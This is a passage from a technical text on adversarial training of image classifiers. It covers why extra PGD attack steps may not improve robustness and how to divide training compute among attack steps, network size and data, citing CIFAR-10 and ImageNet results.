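When a test attack with more steps exposes a weakness, it is sensible to train with more steps, but this doesn't always make the network more robust. The network may be too small to classify the attacked images, or the attack may be too strong for the early epochs. The network may also fit its attacked training images without becoming more robust on new ones. Even when the attack finds the highest loss in the box, the weight updates may fail to lower it. Extra steps don't fix any of these problems, and they can reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

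### The network is too small

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately, but when trained against PGD, they gave every image the same label.

Ignoring the input can be the best solution available to a small network. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 on every image has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If the attack pushes the average loss above 2.30 for every useful classifier the network can represent, ignoring the input gives a lower loss. A stronger attack makes this more likely.

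Larger networks don't fail so completely, but their size still affects how much accuracy they lose. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
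| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 points for the narrow network and 7.9 points for the wide one, compared with ordinary training. For the eight-layer network of Wang, Ma and colleagues, accuracy fell 23 points, from 89.39% to 66.31%.

These experiments vary the network and the kind of attack, but not the number of PGD steps, so they don't show how many steps are too many for a network of a given size. A larger network also doesn't remove the other limits. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10. Wider networks reached higher peak robustness, but at every width the network was clearly less robust by the end of training.

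### The attack is too strong too early

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that strong attacks are useful late in training but unnecessary, and perhaps harmful, at the start. Their evidence relies on FOSC, the measure from the discussion of step sizes. FOSC uses the gradient at the attacked image to estimate the most that the loss could still rise within the box.

Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected from the low FOSC values early in training that the network was overfitting to strong examples too soon, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of attacked images with a FOSC below 0.1 late in training rose from under 30% to over 35%.

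They then tried a gradual version, which stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a limit that shrinks to zero by epoch 100. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a 30-step attack that uses a margin loss.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | PGD-10 throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer | Gradual schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
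| Wide | Ordinary PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | Gradual schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gain is much smaller under the margin attack, at 0.9 points on the small network and 0.5 on the wide one. AutoAttack didn't exist yet, and these figures suggest it would have shown a smaller gain than PGD-20 does. The wide baseline's accuracies are also identical to those Mądry and colleagues published, so it was probably not a new run under matched conditions.

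The low early FOSC values are weaker evidence than they seem, because FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient and early networks may have smaller gradients. If every gradient halves, FOSC halves too, even if the attack ends at the same point. Dividing FOSC by the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient values removes this effect. The result is 1 at the unaltered image and 0 at a corner that matches the gradient's signs.

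*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested a similar idea by training with PGD at a budget of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs and 8/255 after that. This helped only a little compared with using 8/255 throughout. The result suggests that an easier start doesn't always help much, although a smaller budget isn't quite the same as a poorer search within the full budget. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) reports better robustness from a FOSC schedule when adapting a pretrained model through small added weight matrices, a very different setting from training from scratch.

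The theoretical support for strong attacks is better late in training. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared gradient of the true adversarial loss over T weight updates. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The other is proportional to δ, the largest FOSC the attack leaves, and doesn't shrink with more training. An imprecise attack therefore matters most once the first part is small. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the box, so it can have only one maximum there. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around the same image.

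### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that long adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images while its loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. Their main CIFAR-10 run used ten steps of 2/255 and lasted 200 epochs, with cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and ended at 48.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by half a point over the same period, so tracking it would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

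Their results with one-step and ten-step attacks give some idea of whether extra steps help. They ran both attacks in the usual setting and with an ℓ₂ budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Training attack | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
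| One step, budget per pixel | 46.3% | 40.2% | 6.1 |
| Ten steps, budget per pixel | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| One step, ℓ₂ budget | 70.8% | 68.4% | 2.4 |
| Ten steps, ℓ₂ budget | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |

The ℓ₂ comparison is more reliable, because the networks in the first two rows may also have differed in size. Their best checkpoints are ten points apart, an unusually large gap for one step versus ten. With the ℓ₂ budget, ten steps gave slightly higher accuracy at both the best checkpoint and the end of training, but accuracy dropped by almost the same amount between the two. The extra steps therefore seem to have left robust overfitting about as severe.

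Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue instead that robustness falls because the training attack becomes too weak. They measure this weakness by the strength gap, the loss under a stronger attack minus the loss under the training attack, both on the current network. At epoch 21 of FGSM training, the gap jumped and accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% to zero. From then on, the FGSM perturbations did no more harm to a separately trained network than random noise. In PGD-5 training, the gap to PGD-20 kept growing. They conclude that a stronger training attack should reduce the drop. With PGD-10 training, accuracy fell only from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200.

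The FGSM result is catastrophic overfitting, which Rice and colleagues treat as a separate problem from robust overfitting. Running a stronger attack on the training images can reveal it. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on new images and without a collapse. In their long one-step runs, a step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting, while 7/255 avoided it but still produced the 6.1-point drop in the table.

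The growing gap in PGD-5 training is harder to dismiss, and a weakening attack may explain part of the drop there. But the gap could also grow because the network becomes more confident, which can increase the difference in loss between the same two attacks. Training with PGD-10 still lost almost 16 points, so doubling the number of steps did not prevent the drop.

Increasing the budget makes robust overfitting worse. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) tried budgets from 0 to 10/255 and found marked robust overfitting at the large ones but none at the small ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found none at small budgets with the TRADES loss. An attack whose steps are too short to cross the box resembles one with a smaller budget, so making the steps longer or adding more of them could also increase robust overfitting.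 Adding steps is less likely to do so when the attack can already cross the box.

Researchers disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes it to training images that keep a high loss under attack, because their labels act like wrong labels that the network has to memorise. The same images were difficult for two architectures. Another proposal is to drop some low-loss images. *On robust overfitting* (2023) finds that the attacked images become harder to generalise from as robust overfitting sets in, and describes the current understanding as far from conclusive.

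The practical remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 images set aside from the CIFAR-10 training set. For a ResNet-18, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. Adding 500,000 images with automatically generated labels raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. In their main run, keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points, far more than the half point that Gowal and colleagues gained by going from ten attack steps to sixteen.

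### A higher loss may not give a better weight update

The weight update uses the gradient at the point the attack finds, and Danskin's theorem is the usual justification. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the box, max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), and let S* be the set of all changes δ that reach it. For a loss that is smooth in the weights, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h:

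φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S* of ⟨h, ∇L(θ, x + δ, y)⟩

If only one δ reaches the maximum, φ has the same gradient with respect to the weights as the loss at that δ, and a small enough step against this gradient lowers φ. If several do, then by the theorem the slope of φ in any direction is the largest of the loss's slopes in that direction over all of them.

In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction that lowers φ, as long as the gradient isn't zero. Their proof sets h equal to this gradient and shows that φ rises along +h. If φ were smooth, it would then fall along −h. But φ can have a kink where two maxima tie, and at a kink it can rise in both directions.

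*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) shows with a counterexample that the corollary is false. Cevher's lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a short version with one weight w and loss wδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The highest loss over δ is |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives this highest loss, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to w. A step against that gradient, however small the learning rate, makes w negative and raises the highest loss.

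In this example w = 0 is already the best weight, so no update could have helped. The problem can also arise when the weights can still be improved. Suppose an image has two attacked versions, A and B, both with a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to two weights is (3, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. The next table treats both losses as linear and shows the result of one update with a learning rate of 0.01.

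| Gradient used for the update | Loss at A | Loss at B | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B only | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 40% of A plus 60% of B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Updating on either gradient alone makes the network less robust on this image, while the right mixture of the two lowers both losses. More attack steps wouldn't help, because the attack has already reached a maximum, and neither would restarts that keep only the worst result. The losses at A and B don't have to be exactly equal for this to happen. If the loss at B started at 0.99, updating on A alone would still raise the highest loss to 1.04, although a much smaller learning rate would avoid this.

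Near-ties in loss seem to be common on real networks. Cevher reports that attacks from different starts end at clearly separate points with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues also found.

The other two gaps, besides ties, are the non-smooth networks and approximate maxima mentioned earlier. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a non-smooth point, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, where the theorem still applies. But lowering the loss in that region doesn't guarantee a lower maximum over the whole box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, but it still requires at least one truly optimal attack point. If the point is not optimal, its gradient can be zero, and training then stops making progress.

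Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several attacked versions of each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as a search for the best weighted average of the gradients from these versions, like the mixture in the last row of the table. On CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. One possible reason is that PGD training reaches different maxima in different epochs, so its updates balance out over time.

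Even an exact attack doesn't guarantee smooth training. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the highest loss an attack can cause. (The step size in their title is the learning rate.) They prove that for some datasets the adversarial loss rises infinitely often during training, whereas in ordinary training the loss eventually decreases steadily. The classifier still converges to the most robust direction, so the result concerns only the speed of training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds a related problem in neural networks, where attacked images produce larger and more variable weight gradients than unaltered ones.

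A training attack that finds a higher cross-entropy loss can also miss a misclassification elsewhere in the box. Suppose one point in the box gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, with the correct class first. The cross-entropy loss is higher at the first point (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) therefore let the attack maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while the weight update still minimises cross-entropy. According to Cevher, ten-step training with this method showed no robust overfitting under PGD-20.

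The method needs a separate attack for each wrong class, which means nine attacks for CIFAR-10. Changing the attack loss doesn't reliably help either, as Gowal and colleagues showed in their margin-loss experiment.

### The cost in accuracy on unaltered images

A stronger attack can improve robustness, but its drawbacks can outweigh the gain. The table lists changes, in percentage points, from experiments in earlier sections.

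| Change in the training attack | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Evaluation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 steps, extra data (Gowal and colleagues) | −1.6 | +4.9 | Auto-PGD and targeted attacks |
| 10 to 16 steps, extra data (Gowal and colleagues) | −0.2 | +0.5 | Auto-PGD and targeted attacks |
| 10 to 15 steps with AWP (Jia and colleagues) | −0.6 | +0.2 | AutoAttack |
| Ordinary to learned steps, larger network (Xu and colleagues) | −2.8 | +1.3 | AutoAttack |
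| 5 to 20 steps on ImageNet (Xie and Yuille) | −4.5 | +2.3 | PGD-2000 |

The smallest changes are within the usual variation between runs. The gains in the first four rows come from strong attacks, but a plain PGD test can make them look larger, as it did with AWP.

If all errors are equally harmful, a change that loses C points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains R points under attack is worthwhile only if more than C/(C + R) of the inputs are attacks. This threshold is about 25% for going from two steps to sixteen in the first row, but 66% for going from five to twenty on ImageNet.

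### Finding the limit before adding steps

Three average losses on a checkpoint from late in training help identify the limit. The network should be in evaluation mode with its weights fixed.

- **Training loss:** the loss on a sample of training images under the training attack.
- **Test loss:** the loss on held-out images under the same attack.
- **Attack loss:** the loss on the same training images under a much stronger attack, such as 100 steps from five random starts, keeping the highest loss for each image.

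The strength gap of Li and colleagues is the attack loss minus the training loss. It measures how much the training attack misses. The test loss minus the training loss measures how poorly the network generalises. If the training loss is 0.90, the attack loss 0.95 and the test loss 1.60, a better attack could raise the loss on the training images by only about 0.05, while the gap to new images is 0.70. More steps are then unlikely to help much.

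| Pattern | Likely limit | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss far above training loss | Training attack too weak | More steps, or a better step size |
| Training loss stuck near ln(number of classes) | Network too small, or attack too strong too early | A weaker attack for the first epochs, then a larger network |
| All three losses high and close together | Network too small, or training too short | A larger network or longer training |
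| Training and attack losses falling together, test loss rising | Robust overfitting | An earlier checkpoint or more data |
| Training loss erratic or no longer falling, attack loss close to it | Weight updates | A lower learning rate |

The strength gap is the first thing to check, because a low training loss is little evidence of robustness if the attack is weak. Robust accuracy on the held-out images is also worth checking, since a few very confident mistakes can raise the test loss while accuracy is still improving.

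If the training loss is stuck near ln(number of classes), a short run with a weaker attack for the first 10 to 20 epochs can help show why. If the loss stays low after training switches back to the full attack, the original attack was too strong too early. If it climbs back to the same value, the network is probably too small.

A different test is needed to tell whether the weight updates are the problem. The trainer attacks a batch, updates a copy of the network once, and measures the loss at the old attacked points. The trainer then attacks the same images again from several starts and compares the highest losses before and after the update. If, over many batches, the loss at the old points falls but the highest loss doesn't, the updates are only moving the high-loss points elsewhere in the box. A lower learning rate or gradients from several attacked versions of each image may then help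 more than extra attack steps.

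## Spending a fixed amount of compute

With a fixed amount of compute, taking more attack steps leaves less for longer training, more data or larger networks. On small images, even the largest training runs still normally use ten steps. On ImageNet, most researchers take only one to three steps and get more robustness from larger networks and better training recipes.

### What eight fewer steps pay for

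By the K + 1 rule, 100 epochs of ten-step training take 1,100 forward and backward passes per image. Two-step training takes 300, which leaves 800 for other uses.

| Use of the freed compute | What two-step training can then afford |
|---|---|
| More epochs | 367 instead of 100 |
| More data | 3.7 times as many images, each seen as often as before |
| A larger network | 3.7 times as much computation per pass |
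| More runs | Two further full runs, with 200 passes left over |

The exact saving depends on how much compute an attack step takes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure compute in forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes if it computes gradients for the weights, but only about as much as one if it computes them for the pixels alone. An attack step therefore counts as two forward passes and an ordinary training step as three. Ten-step training then takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes per image and two-step training takes 7, so the same compute allows 3.3 times as much training instead of 3.7.

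Extra epochs work better with new images, because repeating the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 367 epochs risks robust overfitting. A larger batch doesn't use the freed passes, since each image still needs the same number. It also needs more memory and makes fewer weight updates per epoch, but it can shorten a run on hardware with spare capacity.

### Three training attacks on a fast schedule

Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three attacks. They sped up each run by using a short schedule, in which the learning rate rose from zero to a maximum and fell back to zero, and by doing much of the arithmetic at half precision. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and they tested the networks with PGD-50-10.

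| Training attack | Time | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, step of 10/255 | 12 minutes | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats per batch | 21 minutes | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD-7 | 69 minutes | 82.46% | 50.69% |

PGD-7 gained 4.6 points over FGSM-RS but took 5.7 times as long to train. Dividing each total training time by the published time per epoch gives about 39 epochs for PGD-7 and 29 for FGSM-RS. The extra epochs probably don't explain the 4.6-point gain, since Li and colleagues trained FGSM-RS for 110 epochs and got only 45.4%.

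The best choice therefore depends on the target robust accuracy. FGSM-RS reached 45% in 6.3 minutes, while PGD-7 and "free" training each took about 17.5 minutes. More epochs of plain FGSM-RS are unlikely to be enough to reach 50%, so that target requires more attack steps or one of the stabilised one-step methods.

Shortening the training schedule saved far more time than cutting steps did. On the same hardware, the original PGD-7 recipe of Mądry and colleagues would take 4,966 minutes (83 hours), while the fast PGD-7 run that reached 45% took 17.5 minutes, a 284-fold reduction. Training for 10 epochs instead of 205 accounts for a factor of about 20. Faster epochs, which come from a different network as well as half precision, account for a factor of about 14. Going from seven steps to one cut the time by a further factor of 2.8.

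### How "free" training reuses gradients

In ordinary PGD training, the backward pass for the weight update could also supply a gradient for the pixels, but the algorithm doesn't use it. "Free" training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both gradients:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images, and run one forward and one backward pass to get gradients for the weights and the pixels.
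2. Update the weights.
3. Move δ by the full budget in the direction of the pixel gradient's signs, and clip it.
4. Repeat with the same batch until it has had m passes, then carry δ over to the next batch.

To keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m. With eight repeats, a 200-epoch run goes through the dataset only 25 times. The training data therefore varies less from one update to the next, and each attack step uses a gradient from weights that have just changed.

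The next table shows the effect of m. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Repeats (m) | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 71.21% | 36.25% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 64.45% | 43.40% |
| 6 | | | 60.64% | 41.89% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 58.12% | 40.00% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | | |

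Accuracy on unaltered images falls with every increase in m. Robust accuracy rises and then falls, peaking at eight repeats on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network with eight repeats trained in 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for the PGD-7 network, and was a point more accurate under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, however, Croce and Hein found that a "free" network was 2.6 points less accurate than the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues.

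Shafahi and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks that allow a direct comparison between attack steps and network size. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255, with four repeats for the "free" runs. The times for the two larger networks are estimates from the published ratios.

| Training | Network | Unaltered images | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | ResNet-50 | 60.21% | 31.82% | 3,016 |
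| "Free" | ResNet-101 | 63.34% | 34.33% | about 5,100 |
| "Free" | ResNet-152 | 64.45% | 35.99% | about 7,200 |
| PGD-2 | ResNet-50 | 64.13% | 36.32% | 10,435 |

The ResNet-152 came within 0.4 points of the two-step ResNet-50 and took about 30% less time to train. But a larger network also takes more computation every time someone uses it, which can soon outweigh the time saved in training. The two-step attack could probably have been improved without more computation, because its steps were 2/255, so from a random start only half the pixels could reach the correct edge.

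"Free" training has also lost much of its speed advantage. With both methods at half precision, Wong and colleagues needed 12.1 hours to train on ImageNet with FGSM-RS and 38.8 hours with "free" training. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.18% for FGSM-RS and 31.08% for "free" training, although the "free" network was five percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. Part of the time saved by FGSM-RS came from starting with small images, with an epoch taking 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last.

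### How YOPO takes steps in the first layer only

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, save computation in a different way. A change to the pixels affects the rest of the network only through the output of the first layer. If z is that output, the chain rule splits the pixel gradient into two factors:

∇L with respect to δ = p · ∂z/∂δ, where p = ∂L/∂z

YOPO splits the gradient of the loss with respect to the input into two factors. The first, p, is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output, and computing it takes a pass through the whole network. The other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once per round and holds it fixed for n attack steps. After m rounds, it adds up the weight gradients from all the rounds and updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 runs five rounds of three steps, so it takes 15 attack steps with about as much compute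 as five full passes.

The fixed p becomes out of date as the pixels move, so the later steps in each round are less accurate. If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so ∂z/∂δ is constant and all n steps in a round have the same signs. Three steps of 2/255 then have the same effect as one step of 6/255. In such a network, YOPO-5-3 searches no more finely than five long PGD steps. Its advantages are that it moves the pixels farther in total and uses every full pass for the weight update.

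Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer Wide ResNet. The epoch counts come from their general settings.

| Training attack | Epochs | Minutes | Minutes per epoch | Unaltered images | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 105 | 1,134 | 10.8 | 90.07% | 39.18% |
| PGD-5 | 105 | 1,574 | 15.0 | 89.65% | 43.85% |
| PGD-10 | 105 | 2,713 | 25.8 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 40 | 299 | 7.5 | 87.27% | 43.04% |
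| YOPO-5-3 | 40 | 476 | 11.9 | 86.70% | 47.98% |

YOPO-5-3 took less than a fifth of the time of PGD-10, but much of this saving came from training for fewer epochs. Each YOPO-5-3 epoch was 2.2 times as fast, and PGD-10 ran for 2.6 times as many epochs. A fair test would also give PGD a short schedule, which worked well for Wong and colleagues.

There are two further reasons to doubt the baselines. Both accuracies in the PGD-10 row are identical to published figures for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so they may not come from the run that Zhang and colleagues timed. The three- and five-step attacks may also have been unable to reach the edge of the allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected this problem in a three-step baseline with 32.51% robust accuracy, the same figure that Zhang and colleagues report for PGD-3 on a ResNet-18.

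"Free" training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that it updates the weights after every pass. Shafahi and colleagues ran "free" training with ten repeats, using the same network and batch size as Zhang and colleagues. It scored 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3, so YOPO's extra first-layer steps gave no visible advantage in robustness.

### Steps, epochs and network size on ImageNet

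The clearest evidence about how to divide compute on ImageNet comes from Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). They trained ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network, at a perturbation budget of 4/255 using Auto-PGD, usually with two steps. They tested the networks with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

Each run's compute is roughly its number of epochs times the passes per epoch times the computation per pass. In the next table, these estimates are scaled so that the smallest is 1. They leave out the ordinary training that each network had before adversarial training began.

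| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Steps | Relative cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 million | 50 | 1 | 1.0 | 46.4% |
| Tiny | 29 million | 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 47.5% |
| Small | 50 million | 50 | 2 | 2.9 | 52.4% |
| Base | 89 million | 50 | 2 | 5.2 | 54.4% |
| Tiny | 29 million | 300 | 2 | 9.0 | 49.5% |
| Tiny | 29 million | 300 | 3 | 12.0 | 50.2% |
| Base | 89 million | 250 | 2 | 26.1 | 56.1% |
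| Base | 89 million | 250 | 3 | 34.8 | 56.3% |

A larger network was by far the best use of compute. The small network, trained for 50 epochs with two-step attacks, beat the tiny one, trained for 300 epochs with three-step attacks, by 2.3 points while using about a quarter of the compute. On the tiny network, extra steps and extra epochs gave similar gains per pass. Going from 50 epochs to 300 added 2.0 points for 750 more passes per image, and a third step added another 0.7 points for 300 more.

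The third step gained only 0.14 points on the base network, or seven of the 5,000 test images. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.90% to 75.18%. Singh and colleagues conclude that two steps are a good compromise between robustness and training time.

Changes to the recipe helped more than adding steps or epochs. For the tiny network, starting from an ordinarily trained network instead of random weights raised robust accuracy from 37.6% to 42.2%, and heavier data augmentation raised it to 47.5%. Ordinary training takes one pass per image per epoch, and downloading a trained network avoids most of it. Augmentation adds no passes, but it seems to need a start from a trained network, because training failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random weights.

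The type of attack mattered about as much as the number of steps. On a tiny ConvNeXt with an ordinary first layer, two steps of Auto-PGD gave 46.5% robust accuracy and two steps of plain PGD gave 45.4%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 1.8 points lower with Auto-PGD. On the base network, the image size at test time had a larger effect than a third step. Using images 256 pixels wide instead of 224 raised the two-step version's robust accuracy by 1.2 points with no further training, though each prediction takes about 30% more computation.

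Training at a larger perturbation size can also start from a network that is already robust at a smaller one. Singh and colleagues took a base network trained at 4/255 and trained it for 25 more epochs at 8/255. It reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 28.7% for a large transformer that another group had trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs.

### What a scaling law implies about steps

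A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted several to CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Every run used TRADES with ten steps of 2/255, so the laws can't directly show the effect of changing the number of steps. They can predict how much robustness the same compute would add if used for a larger network and more data.

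For images from their best generator, the published parameters of one law give

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 7.53 / D^0.23 + 0.56

Here L is the TRADES test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Robust accuracy is about 1.26 − 0.75L. The first two terms of L shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one doesn't. Training compute is proportional to N × D. If compute grows by a factor of c and is split in the best proportions between network size and data, the first two terms are multiplied by c^−0.117. Doubling the compute therefore shrinks them by about 8%.

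Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that TRADES with K steps takes 2K + 7 forward passes per image. Ten steps therefore take 27, nine times as many as ordinary training. Two steps would take 11, so the compute for ten steps would allow 2.45 times as much training with two. Sixteen steps would take 39, or 44% more than ten.

The next table compares the two ways of using this compute. The step effects come from Gowal and colleagues, who used extra data. The other columns apply the scaling law to the study's smallest run (6 million parameters and 5 million images) and its largest (366 million parameters and 500 million images).

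| Change | Effect of the steps | Effect of the same compute on size and data, smallest run | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 2 steps, spending the freed compute | −4.5 points | +2.8 points | +1.0 point |
| 10 to 16 steps, or 44% more compute elsewhere | +0.5 points | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |

Under the law, a small run gains more from extra data and a larger network than from going beyond ten steps. For the largest run, the two options help about equally, because there is less loss left for scaling to remove. Cutting the attack to two steps seems to do more harm than the saved compute can make up for in the largest run, and could help or hurt the smallest. The 4.5-point drop is probably an overestimate, since Wang and Zhang lost only one point when they replaced seven steps with two longer ones.

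These estimates are rough. They assume that larger networks and more data bring the same gains with two or sixteen steps as with ten, and that the effects of step count Gowal and colleagues measured on a 36-million-parameter network also hold for much smaller and larger ones. An experiment that varied network size, data and number of steps together would give better estimates.

Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous CIFAR-10 record with the same training compute by training a smaller network on more images. Their network had 79 million parameters and scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 267 million and 70.69% for the previous record network. Their scaling laws suggest increasing network size and data at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good.

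However, the scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack, and they judged 727 of these to be invalid for this reason. They also show a training image of a horse that ten PGD steps made look partly like a dog. A stronger training attack might produce more such images and teach the network wrong labels, but they haven't measured how often this happens.

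### Where extra compute goes now

On CIFAR-10, researchers have put most of the extra compute into data and network size. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used ten steps for their baseline with 36 million parameters and 500,000 extra images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues also used ten steps, but their best network had ten times as many parameters and trained on 500 million images. That network set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They took their attack settings from the previous leader on RobustBench and describe ten steps as common practice.

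ImageNet training uses fewer steps. Singh and colleagues compare their networks with those of seven other groups, all trained with one, two or three steps. Two of the strongest, a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B (a type of transformer), were each trained for 300 epochs with three steps. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench two years later, in February 2025, still included the base and large versions of both designs, along with three more models built on the large versions.

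For ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) cuts the attack from ten steps to three to save computation, and doubles the number of epochs so that training converges. By the K + 1 rule, each image needs four passes per epoch instead of eleven, so training for twice as many epochs still uses 27% less computation than the original plan.

Another option is to change the number of steps during training. AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained very large vision models on web-scale data, starts with few attack steps and uses more during a final fine-tuning stage. A hypothetical schedule with one step for 90% of training and three for the rest would average 2.2 passes per image, 45% fewer than the 4 needed for three steps throughout. It would also keep the stronger attack for the end, when Wang, Ma and colleagues found it most useful. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*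 (2026) tests several AdvXL models as image encoders inside larger systems.

Large perturbation budgets are the main case for spending compute on more attack steps rather than elsewhere. At 16/255 on ImageNet, Xie and Yuille were still gaining robustness at thirty steps, so a recipe with two or three steps at 4/255 is a poor guide for budgets that large. A trainer can compare the options with short runs that use the same amount of compute, for example one with more steps, one with a larger network and one with more data, and test all three with the same strong attack.

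## Settings for other norms and for language models

The settings so far are for ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change, an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels can change. Training against one kind of attack gives only partial protection against the others. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) attacked public CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ1 budget of 12, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 4.9% accuracy, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks kept 26.9%.

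Each kind of budget also needs a different step. Suppose the loss is linear and its gradient at two pixels is (4, 3).

| Budget | Best change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (ε, ε) | 7ε |
| ℓ2 | (0.8ε, 0.6ε) | 5ε |
| ℓ1 | (ε, 0) | 4ε |

With two pixels, the ℓ∞ attack changes both by the same amount, the ℓ2 attack changes each in proportion to its gradient, and the ℓ1 attack changes only the one with the larger gradient.

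### ℓ2 attacks

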